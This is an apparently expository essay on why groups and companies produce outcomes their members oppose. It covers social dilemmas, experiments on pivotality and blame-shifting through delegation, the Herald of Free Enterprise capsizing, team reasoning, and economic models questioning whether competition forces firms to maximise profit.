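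| Other technicians who skip | Her result if she tests | Her result if she skips |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | +$400 |
| Five | −$500 | −$100 |
| All nine | −$900 | −$500 |

If all ten skip testing, each ends up $500 worse off than if all had tested. None of them wants this, but none would gain by going back to testing while the others skip it.

All ten would vote for a $450 fine on anyone who skips. Since skipping gains a technician only $400, nobody would skip. But somebody has to check who skipped. Full testing is worth $5,000 a month to the ten together, so an inspector is worth hiring only if he or she costs less than that.

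The technicians might also police one another. Suppose they all start skipping tests for good as soon as anyone does. The first to skip gains $400 once, then loses $500 in every later month that they work together. If there is always more than a four in nine chance that they will still be working together the next month, she is better off testing. This arrangement works only if they notice skipped tests, and it works badly in a depot where people leave every few weeks.

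At the depot, a technician who skips does so for her own gain, knowing that it does harm and that most of the harm falls on her colleagues. People may also contribute to a bad result because they believe it will happen whatever they do, or because none of them knows enough to foresee it. A fine may not stop someone who is sure that a replacement would do the same thing, and it is useless against a danger nobody has noticed. These causes can also combine, as when shareholders sell to a bidder they would vote against, because each gains by selling and thinks her few shares will not decide the outcome.

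### Whether the technicians are irrational

The philosopher Derek Parfit examined cases like the depot in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He also discussed the self-interest theory, which holds that each of us has most reason to do "whatever would be best for himself" (quoted in *Is the Self-Interest Theory Self-Defeating?*, 2010).

Adams (1989) sets out Parfit's definitions of how a theory can defeat itself. A theory is indirectly individually self-defeating if a person who tries to achieve the aims it gives her will, on the whole, achieve them less well. A technician who always calculates her own advantage may find that nobody will swap shifts with her. A theory is directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person is certain to achieve those aims less well than if nobody had followed it. The depot fits this second definition because each of the ten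 technicians does what is best for herself, none of them makes a mistake, and each loses $500.

The encyclopedia article *Derek Parfit* reports that Parfit did not think this refuted the self-interest theory. The theory is about what each person should do given what the others are doing, so a technician who skips has followed it correctly. It does not imply that ten people who follow it will do well as a group.

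Parfit held moral theories to a stricter standard, because a morality is supposed to be a code for everyone. He argued that ordinary morality fails this standard, since it tells people to give priority to their own children, friends and colleagues. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, rejects the standard. Suppose the ten people are supervisors, each of whom can win her own staff $500 in a way that costs every team $100. If each acts only for her staff and wants nothing for herself, all ten teams still end up $500 worse off. So a company cannot escape the problem just by hiring less selfish people, because the result also depends on whom they are unselfish towards.

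David Gauthier argued that acting rationally requires acting morally, even when the moral act is worse for the person. People who can be relied on to keep agreements get better agreements, so it is rational to become such a person, and he thought it was then rational to act like one. On this view, technicians who have promised each other to test would be irrational to skip the tests. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. A technician may do well to become someone who keeps such promises, but it doesn't follow that keeping this one is best for her when nobody is watching.

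If rationality means serving one's own interests, Parfit's reply seems right, and the technicians who skip are instrumentally rational. Whether the group is irrational depends on what sort of group it is. Ten strangers overfishing a lake may have no shared way of making decisions, in which case there is no agent beyond the individuals to call irrational. But the depot belongs to a company, and its managers' job includes noticing that a bonus scheme is producing faulty boilers. If they could stop the skipping for $3,000 a month and do nothing, the company is choosing poor means to its own ends. If stopping it would cost more than it is worth to everyone affected, nobody need be irrational.

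### When one refusal seems to change nothing

A technician who tests her boilers prevents some breakdowns, but an employee often thinks that refusing to take part would prevent nothing. Andrew Fastow, who helped hide Enron's losses as its chief financial officer, later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes Fastow and tests this reasoning in an experiment with real consequences. In it, 124 people each chose between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. If they took the money, a laboratory gassed the mouse, and they had watched a video of the process. Another 128 people chose in groups of eight, without seeing what the others chose. Each could take €10 or nothing, and if at least one person in a group took the money, eight mice died.

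Of those deciding alone, 46.0 per cent took the money. In the groups, 58.6 per cent did, and every group lost all its mice. (The mice were surplus to research and would all have died without the experiment, as participants learned afterwards.)

A person is pivotal if her single choice changes the collective outcome. Here she is pivotal only if the other seven all refuse the money. Let p be the probability she gives to that, and let c be how bad the death of the mice is for her, measured in units of €10. If she takes the money, she gets 1 − c. If she refuses, the mice still die with probability 1 − p, so her expected result is −(1 − p)c. Taking the money is at least as good for her when

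c ≤ 1/p.

Someone who would give up as much as €40 to save eight mice has a c of 4. She refuses the money if she thinks there is an even chance that her choice will decide the outcome, but takes it if she thinks the chance is one in ten. Anyone who expects others to take the money has more reason to take it herself, so a few people who don't care about mice can lead those who do to take the money one after another.

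Participants' answers fitted this account, since those who thought they were less likely to be pivotal took the money more often. From the answers and choices together, Falk and colleagues estimate that the death of eight mice was as bad for the average participant as losing about €71, and that only about 9 per cent would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone. By their own standards, participants ended up on average the equivalent of €65 worse off than if everyone had refused. These figures depend on assumptions about how concern for mice varies between people. On these estimates, every group produced an outcome that a large majority of participants would have rejected.

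The difference between 46.0 and 58.6 per cent could just about be due to chance, but the researchers then found a larger difference with another choice. Participants could take €10 or have €15 go to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7 per cent took the money. In groups of eight, where one person taking the money cancelled the whole €120 donation, 58.3 per cent took it. When the researchers unexpectedly repeated the choice, the share taking the money hardly changed among people deciding alone but rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups, whose members had learned how little turning it down achieved.

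People who take the money might report a low chance of being pivotal merely to excuse themselves. To check, the researchers asked 87 uninvolved people to estimate the same chance, and their estimates were close to the participants'. With 41.7 per cent refusing, the chance that seven others would all refuse was about one in 450. Both groups' estimates were far higher than this, so better information would have made the participants behave worse.

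In another version, the eight members chose in turn, knowing what earlier members had done. Once one member had taken the money, nearly everyone who chose later did too. Only two of the 30 groups saved the donation in each round. Of the members who chose first, 43.3 per cent took the money in the first round and 76.7 per cent in the second.

However, about 18 per cent of the group members who were certain they could not affect the outcome still refused the money, in both the mouse and the charity experiments.

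### Votes and signatures

The rule in these experiments, that a single taker decides for everyone, is unusually harsh. Under majority rule, someone who wants to behave well can hope for help from the others. In an interview with Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, Kajsa Hansson describes three experiments on voting, with nearly 2,000 people in all, that did not find the same effect. In one, participants chose between money for themselves and a donation of measles vaccine. Of those deciding alone, 21.1 per cent took the money, compared with 21.4 per cent of those voting in groups of 49. People voting by majority in groups of five were slightly less willing to take money from charities than people deciding alone.

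The number of votes required may also matter. Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) had groups of three vote on a moral transgression, and found that people voted for it more often when it needed more votes to pass. This was true even of people whose own vote was decisive, so they could not have been relying on the others to pass it. Feess and colleagues conclude that people find guilt easier to bear when they share it, and that some also like a group to agree.

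A company that requires six signatures before it ships a product gives each signatory the power to stop it, so none of them can say that the product would have shipped without her. But if Feess and colleagues are right, each may also sign more readily than a single inspector would, because five other people must sign too.

### Handing the decision to someone else

Executives seldom carry out unpleasant decisions themselves. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. When agents made the decisions, recipients got significantly less, and in many cases close to nothing. A principal could hire an agent whose decisions left her with more, without telling anyone to be mean, and the agent could feel that he was doing what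 she had hired him for.

Delegation does not always have this effect. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, let principals choose whether to delegate. Principals who made the decision themselves gave recipients less than agents gave on behalf of principals who delegated. Perhaps people use an intermediary when they are uncomfortable keeping the money, and the most selfish people don't need one.

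Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, looked at the matter from the victims' side. They put people in groups of four with 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to herself and the second player and 1 each to the other two. In some groups she could instead leave the choice to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unequal division. In some groups one of the two players who stood to lose from it, picked at random, could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points from the others.

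A first player who chose the unequal division herself lost 4.27 points on average. If she delegated the choice and the second player chose the unequal division, she lost 1.31 and the second player lost 3.96. The share of first players who delegated was 17 per cent without the threat of punishment and 56 per cent with it. Under the threat, delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for dividing equally and 4.73 for first players who divided unequally themselves.

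Victims still held the first player partly responsible when she delegated. When she could delegate only to the roll of a die, and the die produced the unequal division, she lost 2.98 points. That was more than she lost when a person chose it for her, but less than the 4.64 she lost for choosing it herself. Victims did not become more suspicious with experience. Their punishments stayed much the same over ten rounds, while delegation rose from 53 per cent of cases in the first five to 66 per cent in the last five.

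Some businesses openly sell this service. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that supplies interim executives who make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the next leader arrives "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

Researchers are less certain about whom people blame when several people decide in turn. In a 2015 experiment by Bartling and others, three people chose one after another between an equal and an unequal division, and recipients punished most heavily the person whose choice settled the result. A later study found the same in larger groups. Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, repeated the experiment with 270 participants but varied which division would stand if nobody changed it and whether chance or school grades determined who got to decide. In her version, punishment depended mainly on who first chose the unequal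 division. If people in companies expect the same treatment, nobody will want to be the first to propose something shabby, but those who support it afterwards will feel fairly safe.

### What a laboratory group can show about a company

Most of these experiments assigned participants to conditions at random, so the decision rule itself probably caused the differences in their behaviour. Such a cause is hard to establish inside a company, where cautious people may avoid certain jobs and ambitious people may seek them. The experiments do not show how often companies use the harmful kind of rule.

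The groups also differ from companies in ways that could skew the results in either direction. The participants were mostly strangers, who could not talk, complain to a regulator or organise a joint refusal. Colleagues can do all three, and a group of eight might have saved its mice if its members had been able to talk for five minutes. On the other hand, participants stood to gain only €10, while employees may have a manager to answer to, a mortgage to pay and a promotion to lose.

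*Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* also argues that people who punish an unequal division may simply dislike getting less, so the games do not prove that players consider the division blameworthy. This objection applies more to the experiments about sharing points than to those about mice, where the person deciding had to weigh harm to a third party.

Companies also distance people from the harm they do. *Corporations seem evil because we anthropomorphize them*, an opinion essay, argues that a large bureaucracy lets employees override their compassion because they are going "by the book", and that specialised work can hide the victims from them altogether. The essay offers no data, and specialisation can hide a danger even from people who are not suppressing compassion.

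### The ferry with its doors open

On 6 March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry operated by the British company Townsend Car Ferries, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The disaster killed 193 people, including many of the crew.

The official inquiry, led by the judge Barry Sheen, reported later that year. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin and did not hear the call to stations. The bosun had been on the car deck, but he told the inquiry that closing the doors, or making sure somebody was there to close them, had never been part of his duties. The chief officer thought he had seen the assistant bosun on his way to the controls, and left for the bridge because his orders required him to be there before the ship sailed. The captain could not see the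 doors from the bridge. Under the ship's standing orders, he assumed the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem, and nobody did because nobody who was awake knew the doors were open.

The same division existed ashore. The company's ships had sailed with their doors open at least five times before, and managers knew about some of these cases but had not told the other captains. The *Herald*'s captain said that if he had known, he would have required a report that the doors were closed. In 1985 another captain asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers treated the idea as a joke. One pointed out that the company already paid someone to close the doors. The company fitted lights to the *Herald*'s sister ships within days of the disaster.

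No private gain could have made it worthwhile for anyone aboard to sail with the doors open, and any of several people could have prevented the disaster with one sentence. That distinguishes the case from both the depot and the mice. The bosun's answer resembles the reasoning of someone who leaves a problem to others, and some managers knew enough to have acted, so ignorance was not the only cause. Sheen blamed the management as well as the crew, and found carelessness at every level of the company. But each person's assumption was fairly sensible if the others were doing their jobs, and under the procedure nobody had to check that they were.

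Better motives alone would not have saved the ship. A captain who cared only about his passengers' safety would also have sailed, given the same orders and beliefs. He needed a light or a spoken report.

### Asking what "we" should do

The technicians and the people deciding about mice might have done better with team reasoning, in which each person asks what "we" should do and then does her part. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed the idea largely through a simple game called Hi-Lo.

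Suppose two factories in one company each make half of a pipe coupling. Their managers cannot reach each other and must each choose the new standard or the old one. If both choose the new standard, each manager gets a $1,000 bonus. If both choose the old one, each gets $400. If they choose differently, the halves do not fit and neither manager gets a bonus.

| | Other manager chooses new | Other manager chooses old |
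|---|---|---|
| She chooses new | $1,000 each | $0 each |
| She chooses old | $0 each | $400 each |

Almost everyone would choose the new standard and think it silly to do otherwise, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why using standard game theory. If p is the probability that the other manager chooses new, then choosing new is worth $1,000p and choosing old is worth $400(1 − p), so she should choose new if p is above 2/7. But his choice depends on what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him. If each expected the other to choose the old standard, each would be right to choose it too, so all that follows from the theory is that each should match the other.

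A manager who thinks as a member of a team compares the four possible combinations, sees that "both new" is best for the two of them, and does her part. She doesn't need to predict what the other manager will do.

One rival explanation is that she has no idea what he will do and gives each choice an even chance. New is then the better bet, because one half is more than 2/7. This is enough to explain her behaviour, but it ignores the fact that her colleague is thinking about the same problem. Bacharach thought that choosing new was plainly rational, and that a theory should explain why it is rational for two people who both reason well.

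At the depot, the team's best plan is for all ten to test, since each technician who skips gains $500 but costs the ten $1,000 in total. A technician who reasons as a member of the team therefore tests, even though this leaves her $400 worse off than skipping. Here team reasoning recommends an act that is against her own interest, which goes further than picking the better of two stable outcomes.

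She may then ask what to do if some of the others are still thinking only of themselves. In Bacharach's account, a team reasoner can allow for that possibility. Sugden thinks a member has reason to do her part only if she can be confident that the others will do theirs. At the depot, each person who skips costs the group a net $500 however many others skip, so someone who cared only about the group's total would test even if she were the only one, though this would leave her $900 out of pocket. Confidence matters more with the mice, because refusing saves no mice unless everyone refuses. If each of the other seven has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that they all do is about 48 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 21 per cent.

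### When the team's goal is one she rejects

Gold and Sugden present team reasoning as an argument. Its premises are roughly that we are the members of a group, that each of us identifies with it and wants its goal achieved, and that a certain plan achieves that goal best. The conclusion is that each of us should do her part in the plan. They treat this as a valid form of instrumental reasoning in which the group, rather than the individual, chooses the means.

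Team reasoning can make it rational for a member to act for her company, even when this is somewhat worse for her, if she identifies with the company and shares its goal. If either condition fails, the argument gives her no reason to act. It also does not show that she ought to identify with the company. Bacharach thought of identification mostly as a psychological change that people undergo when they see how much they depend on each other. A company can encourage it, but a technician who has never felt part of the company makes no reasoning error by asking what is best for herself.

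Suppose a bank tells its sales staff to sell as much insurance as possible to borrowers, many of whom could never claim on it. One saleswoman is fond of her colleagues and thinks of them as "we", but she rejects this goal. Her attachment to the team does not make it rational for her to sell the policies. It may give her a reason to argue about the goal, since "What should we do?" can also be a question about what to aim at. If she loses the argument, she can refuse, leave, or stay and sell for the wage. If she stays, the team's goal would be a misleading explanation of her conduct, because she is selling for the pay. The bank's pay scheme can get the policies sold whether or not she shares the goal.

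Loyalty within a team can also harm people outside it. Suppose the ten technicians learn that an untested boiler has poisoned a customer with carbon monoxide. If "we" means the ten, the best plan may be for everyone to keep quiet. Selfish technicians would find this hard, because an investigator could offer to spare the first one who talked. Technicians who reason as a team might keep the secret for years. So team reasoning can prevent the members of a group from harming one another, but it doesn't stop them from agreeing to harm someone else, such as the customer, if they don't count her as one of "us".

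Team reasoning also does not supply missing facts. The bosun and the captain of the *Herald* could both have asked what the crew ought to do and concluded that it should sail. At most, people who think of a job as "ours" may be more inclined to mention an open door that is not their responsibility.

### How often every member loses

The most extreme possibility is a company that steadily pursues an aim of its own against the wishes of everyone in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, doubts that most companies, in most circumstances, act in a unified way against the non-financial interests of all their executives, directors, employees and shareholders at once. He says this in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, where he argues that companies are a poor analogy for a superintelligent AI.

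He accepts that some companies, such as tobacco companies, have treated the outside world appallingly. But the people inside a company have lives of their own and do not always want the same things. An executive may pass up a gain for the company because she fears being prosecuted or publicly disgraced herself. If she committed a crime for the company's sake, she would bear much of the risk and other people would get most of the benefit. Few directors or employees will do whatever it takes to keep the company alive.

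These are good reasons to expect the extreme case to be rare, and the examples in this section do not contradict them. The *Herald*'s crew did not want the ship to sail with its doors open, but nobody was pursuing that result. The technicians all lose by skipping tests, but each is looking after herself, so they are hardly acting in a unified way. A tobacco company does act in a unified way, and many of its members benefit from it.

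A board that reasons from its majority findings can adopt a plan that every director opposes. People may also go along with a plan because each wrongly believes that the others want it. The management scholar Jerry Harvey called this the Abilene paradox in 1974, after a long, hot family drive to Abilene, Texas. All four travellers later admitted that they had never wanted to go. In a company, such a plan might go on for months if nobody dared to speak first. But one honest remark may be enough to end it, and if the plan makes every member miserable, they all have a reason to make that remark.

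Nobody seems to have counted how often companies do things that all their members oppose, and counting would be hard. Employees who strongly object tend to leave, and those who stay may come to approve of what they do. It is also unclear what a member "wants" if she dislikes a practice but likes the salary it pays for. Yudkowsky's claim concerns only non-financial interests, so by his standard the company acts against an employee who hates selling useless insurance but does it for the commission. If her pay is counted too, she may prefer the job to any other she could get.

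In milder cases, which are probably much more common, a company does something that a few of its members gain from but most would vote against. The charity experiment followed this pattern. Most people who decided alone chose the donation, but when donating required eight people to refuse the money together, no group refused it.

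## Does competition force companies to maximise profit?

A company could maximise profit even if none of its members meant it to. If companies go out of business when they earn less than they could, the ones left will be those that earned the most. Economists call this as-if maximisation, meaning that companies behave as a maximiser would, whether or not anyone is trying to maximise.

### Survival by luck and imitation

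The argument began with a doubt about whether anyone can aim at maximum profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) points out that a manager who cannot foresee the future has to choose among actions that each have many possible outcomes. Suppose one new product will bring in between $1 million and $3 million, and another will bring in anything from a loss of $4 million to a gain of $10 million. Either could prove more profitable, so a manager told to maximise profit would still not know which to launch. Alchian objects that choosing the product with the higher average profit ignores how widely the results are spread.

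He therefore looks at results instead of intentions. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An observer might call them far-sighted, though they were lucky. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

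Alchian thinks economists can make predictions about companies in the same way. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says he will not change the size of his workforce. Companies that already use more machinery and less labour will now have lower costs than the rest, so they will be more likely to survive, and the average company will come to use less labour.

Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted a century may also have survived by luck.

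Real managers copy what successful companies seem to have in common, such as a customary mark-up on cost, rather than choosing at random. Sometimes they copy badly and hit on something better. They also learn by trial and error, but Alchian doubts that this leads them to the best possible result. He compares them to a short-sighted grasshopper on a heap of rocks. It can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but it may never reach the top of the heap, because it would first have to go down.

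In 1953, Milton Friedman drew the bolder conclusion that companies, in a wide range of circumstances, behave "as if they were seeking rationally to maximize their expected returns". He compared them to an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he had worked out the angles mathematically, though he hasn't. He argued that companies whose habits happen to produce this behaviour prosper and expand, while the others lose resources. He also thought that economists had used the assumption successfully in countless applications.

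People often cite the two arguments together. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists and defenders of the maximisation principle both claim Alchian's article as their own. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (2014), Manne and Zywicki conclude from it that companies cannot really operate as rational maximisers, but that economists can still make useful predictions because markets select the companies that fit best. Alchian was more cautious than Friedman. He says that survival takes positive profits, not maximum profits, and that a company only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf".

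### What kind of rationality this would be

If Friedman is right, an economist can predict what companies will do by working out what would earn them the most. That would not make the companies instrumentally rational, because a company that found the cheapest method by luck did not choose it as a means to an end. The lucky travellers likewise had no better reason for taking their road than the stranded ones had for taking theirs. Nor would accurate predictions show that maximum profit is worth having.

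Some executives say that competition leaves them no choice but to maximise profit. If a company could not survive on less than the maximum profit, directors who wanted it to last would have to maximise profit, whatever their reason for keeping it going. Someone who ran a mill to keep a town employed would have the same instrumental reason to maximise profit as someone who ran it to get rich.

Competition would force companies to maximise profit under what economists call perfect competition, in which many small companies sell identical products, new companies can enter freely, and everyone knows the best methods and the relevant facts about the future. The price then falls to the lowest possible cost, including an ordinary return to investors. If that cost is $10 a unit, a company that spends $10.05 will eventually fail. The economist Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that companies in active competition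 would survive in the long run only if they came close to the optimum, by luck or by skill (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007).

### Why the best companies might not take over

The economist Sidney Winter began to examine the selection argument in the 1960s and found that it needs more than competition. One requirement is that companies have lasting habits, because selection can favour a way of doing business only if the companies that use it keep using it. Suppose a bakery sets its prices at random every month and happens to choose the best ones in March. It earns more that month, but this does nothing to spread good pricing, because it chooses new prices in April.

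For competition to select profit-maximisers, profitable companies also have to grow. If the best-run bakery in a city stays at one shop because its owner likes to know her customers, it takes little business from badly run ones. Some companies must also already be maximising profit, since competition can select only from what companies actually try.

Winter and the economist Richard Nelson later saw a further difficulty, which is that the most profitable rule may depend on market conditions. Companies that keep large stocks may do best while supplies are scarce, then lose out to companies with small stocks once supplies are plentiful. If conditions change every few years, neither kind may have time to drive out the other. In 1982, however, Nelson and Winter built a model in which selection works as Friedman expected. Its companies pay for their growth out of retained earnings, so the maximisers,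 which retain the most, come to dominate. But prices in the model are fixed and every company has the same technology, so the same rule is always best.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that people who believe companies maximise profit because of selection should put selection into their theories and see what follows. Several economists later did so, but their results were not what Friedman had expected.

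### Maximisers that go bankrupt

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model companies that have uncertain earnings and fail if they run out of money. Each company decides how much risk to take and how much to pay its investors. Each extra dollar of capital adds less to future earnings than the last. They define a company's profit as the present value of the payments it is expected to make to investors before it fails.

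A company that maximises this profit will build up its capital reserve to a certain level and pay out everything above it. A larger reserve would make failure less likely, but beyond that level the extra safety from keeping another dollar is worth less than paying it out. Because the reserve never grows past that level, a long enough run of losses will eventually exhaust it. Dutta and Radner prove that such a company is certain to fail.

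A company that pays out less than it earns on average may last forever. In their simplest case, the chance of this is

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s),

where m is average yearly earnings, w is the yearly payout, y is the starting reserve and s is the variance of yearly earnings. Suppose a company earns $3 million a year on average, with a variance of 8 (in millions of dollars squared), and pays out $2 million. If it starts with $4 million, its chance of never failing is about 63 per cent. With $8 million, it is about 86 per cent. If the payout is as large as average earnings, the chance is zero.

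A company that hoards cash like this can still raise money from investors if it is productive enough. Suppose investors demand payments with a present value of $1.20 for every dollar they put in, and a company could provide $1.50. Its founder can satisfy the investors and still have 30 cents to use as she likes, including on extra safety. Only a company that can barely provide $1.20 has to maximise profit to get the money. If some companies like the founder's start up every year, the ones that never fail accumulate while the profit-maximisers keep failing, so eventually almost none of the surviving companies maximise profit.

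Dutta and Radner describe a case where the usual argument does hold. If anyone could copy the most productive company immediately and without limit, investors would never fund a company that did less than its best. Even a short delay in copying leaves companies some room to do less than their best.

The practical importance of this result depends on how long "eventually" is. Imagine a company that never keeps more than $3 million in reserve, loses $1 million in a bad year, and can refill the reserve in one good year. It fails after three bad years in a row. On average, it will last about 1,100 years if one year in ten is bad, but only about 50 if three in ten are. Investors might also rescue a sound company that has had bad luck, although Dutta and Radner argue that rescues cost money and may become more expensive each time.

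The survivors in this model may also look much like profit-seekers from day to day. They can buy low, sell high and differ from maximisers only in how much cash they keep. So the model gives strong reason to doubt that survivors must maximise profit, but only weak reason to doubt that they care a good deal about it.

### Efficient companies that disappear

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, remove the uncertainty and get a result that at first favours Friedman. Each company in their main model grows only by reinvesting its own revenue. If two companies have the same technology and equally patient owners, a company that maximises its return drives out one that keeps falling short of the maximum.

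However, a less efficient company can outgrow a more efficient one if its owner is more patient and reinvests more. Suppose one owner reinvests 90 per cent of her revenue and earns a return of 14 per cent on it, so her company grows by 2.6 per cent a year. Another runs his company less well and earns only 10 per cent, but he reinvests 95 per cent of his revenue, so his company grows by 4.5 per cent a year and will eventually dominate hers.

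The most efficient companies can lose even when their owners are equally patient. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, four companies turn the same material into two products, here called nuts and bolts. One unit of material yields the following.

| Company | Nuts | Bolts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Together, companies 1 and 2 could make more of both products than company 3 or company 4 does from the same material. For example, if company 1 used 30 per cent of a unit of material and company 2 used the rest, they would make 0.335 nuts and 0.73 bolts, which is more of each than company 4 makes. In a competitive equilibrium only companies 1 and 2 would operate.

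But nuts are of little use without bolts. If company 1 has grown too large, there are too many nuts and their price collapses, so company 1 shrinks. Nuts then become scarce and expensive, and it grows too large again. A company that grows by 60 per cent one year and halves the next ends up with 80 per cent of what it started with. Companies 3 and 4 make a more even mixture, so these swings affect them less. When customers strongly want the two products together, Blume and Easley find that only the two inefficient companies survive. A newcomer with company 1's technology could start with a third of the economy's capital and still lose it. If companies 1 and 2 merged, a single owner could balance their output and drive the others out.

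Investors who could foresee all this would move their money to the right companies, and the swings would stop. Nobody would then fund an inefficient company, so there would be none for selection to remove. If some investors are mistaken, the outcome depends on whether they lose their money. Blume and Easley give examples in which mistaken investors keep their money and sustain unprofitable companies by continually investing in them. Their 2007 survey reports that the market favours investors with correct beliefs when people can trade every risk and are equally patient, but that it may not when markets are incomplete.

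These examples show what can happen but not how often it does. The swings occur only if customers are very unwilling to substitute one product for the other and companies cannot borrow to get through a bad year. But according to the selection argument, competition leads to maximisation whatever anyone intends, so a few plausible exceptions are enough to show that the argument needs evidence about the particular market.

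### When aiming at profit lowers it

Selection may also fail to favour managers who try to maximise profit, because trying can be a disadvantage. Suppose two companies sell the same product, each unit costs $10 to make, and the price in dollars is 40 minus the total number of units they make. A company whose rival makes r units earns the most profit by making (30 − r)/2 units. When both managers maximise profit, each company makes 10 units, sells them at $20 each and earns $100.

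Now suppose the owner of company A pays her manager a small fraction of a score equal to the company's profit plus $7.50 for every unit sold. The manager behaves as though each unit cost only $2.50, so he makes 15 units. The manager of company B expects this and cuts back to 7.5. The price falls to $17.50, and company A earns $112.50 while company B earns $56.25. Company A makes more profit than it would if its manager tried to maximise profit.

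John Vickers described this strategy, called strategic delegation, in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd developed it in 1987. The second owner can do the same. If both owners choose the bonus that is best given the other's choice, each adds $6 a unit to the score. The table lists company A's profit first and company B's second.

| | B rewards profit only | B also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
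| A rewards profit only | $100, $100 | $64, $112 |
| A also rewards sales | $112, $64 | $72, $72 |

Each owner does better by rewarding sales, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if neither did. They are in the same position as the boiler technicians who skip the final test. Requiring managers to aim only at profit would help both owners if the rule applied to both, but an owner bound by it alone would lose money.

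The bonus works only if the rival manager knows about it and believes it will last. If company B's manager does not know about it and makes his usual 10 units, company A's extra output lowers the price to $15, and company A earns $75 instead of $100. If he does believe the bonus will last and makes only 7.5 units, company A would earn the most, about $127, by secretly dropping the bonus and making 11.25 units. A rival who suspects this will not cut back, and both companies return to 10 units. Publishing the manager's contract is therefore not enough if the owner can privately change it.

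A company can commit itself more visibly, for example through its constitution. Kelsey and Milne (2006), in *Imperfect Competition and Corporate Governance*, show that giving customers some say in a company's decisions can have the same effect as a sales bonus. Customers want low prices, so the company will sell more and its rivals may retreat. Up to a point, this raises its profit. Kelsey and Milne conclude that a founder who wants to sell her company for as much as possible should only in exceptional circumstances give it a constitution that leads it to maximise profit.

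If the company can keep changing its constitution, the advantage disappears. Each new group in control has a reason to bring in more people who want low prices, to make the company seem more aggressive than it is. Kelsey and Milne show that the company eventually loses all its market power. In the example, the price would fall to $10 and nobody would earn a profit.

The direction of the effect depends on how the companies compete. When they sell similar but not identical products and compete by setting prices, a company gains by appearing less aggressive, because its rivals then feel safe raising their own prices. It might even benefit from having a rival's shareholders among the people who control it. Rewarding managers for sales is therefore not always in the owners' interest, though an owner who wants profit may still have reason to hire a manager who wants something else.

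Kelsey and Milne also mention a case in which companies not run for profit beat those that were. Farmers in the American Midwest often had only one grain elevator (a storehouse that buys and ships grain) within reach, and it could pay them very little. Between 1903 and 1913, farmer-owned cooperative elevators expanded rapidly at the expense of for-profit ones. A cooperative that gave its members better prices earned less profit on each bushel but attracted the grain.

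### How close real companies come

None of these models shows how close real companies come to maximum profit. To measure that, researchers have to estimate what a company could have earned, which is hard to do from outside. A company that falls short of the estimate may have made a mistake, but it may also have costs the researchers can't see, or goals other than profit.

Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow found in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (2019) that most of the American food, drug and general store chains they studied charged nearly the same prices in all their stores. Customers in some neighbourhoods are much more sensitive to price than in others, so a chain would normally earn more by charging less in some stores and more in others. Using sales records to estimate how demand varied between stores, they calculated that the typical chain gave up about $16 million a year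 in profit.

People in the industry often explained this by managers' reluctance to change and by worries about the brand. The chains are making a mistake if the reason is managers' reluctance. If the worries about the brand are right, the chains may not be able to gain all of the $16 million, because customers who found the same soup cheaper across town might stop trusting them. Concern for poor customers is a less likely explanation, since poor customers would tend to pay relatively less if prices varied.

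Prices that end in 99 cents provide a cleaner test, because a chain can change the last digit without treating any neighbourhood differently. Avner Strulov-Shlain (2023) examined 3,500 products at 25 American chains in *More Than a Penny's Worth*. Shoppers reacted to a rise from $4.99 to $5.00 as if it were more than 20 cents. The chains used many prices ending in 99, but they set prices as if shoppers reacted much less strongly than they did. He estimated that this cost them 1 to 4 per cent of their gross profit. Error or habit seems the best explanation, because it is hard to think of an aim other than profit that would explain the pattern.

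Electricity auctions let researchers observe more of what a company knows. In the Texas market, sellers submitted hourly schedules of how much power they would supply at each price. Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller (2008) had data on the sellers' costs as well as their bids, so they could work out which schedule would have earned each seller the most. One large seller, Reliant, obtained roughly four-fifths of the gain available to it, while many smaller sellers obtained less than half. These smaller sellers asked such high prices for additional power that they often sold nothing extra, even when they could have produced it cheaply.

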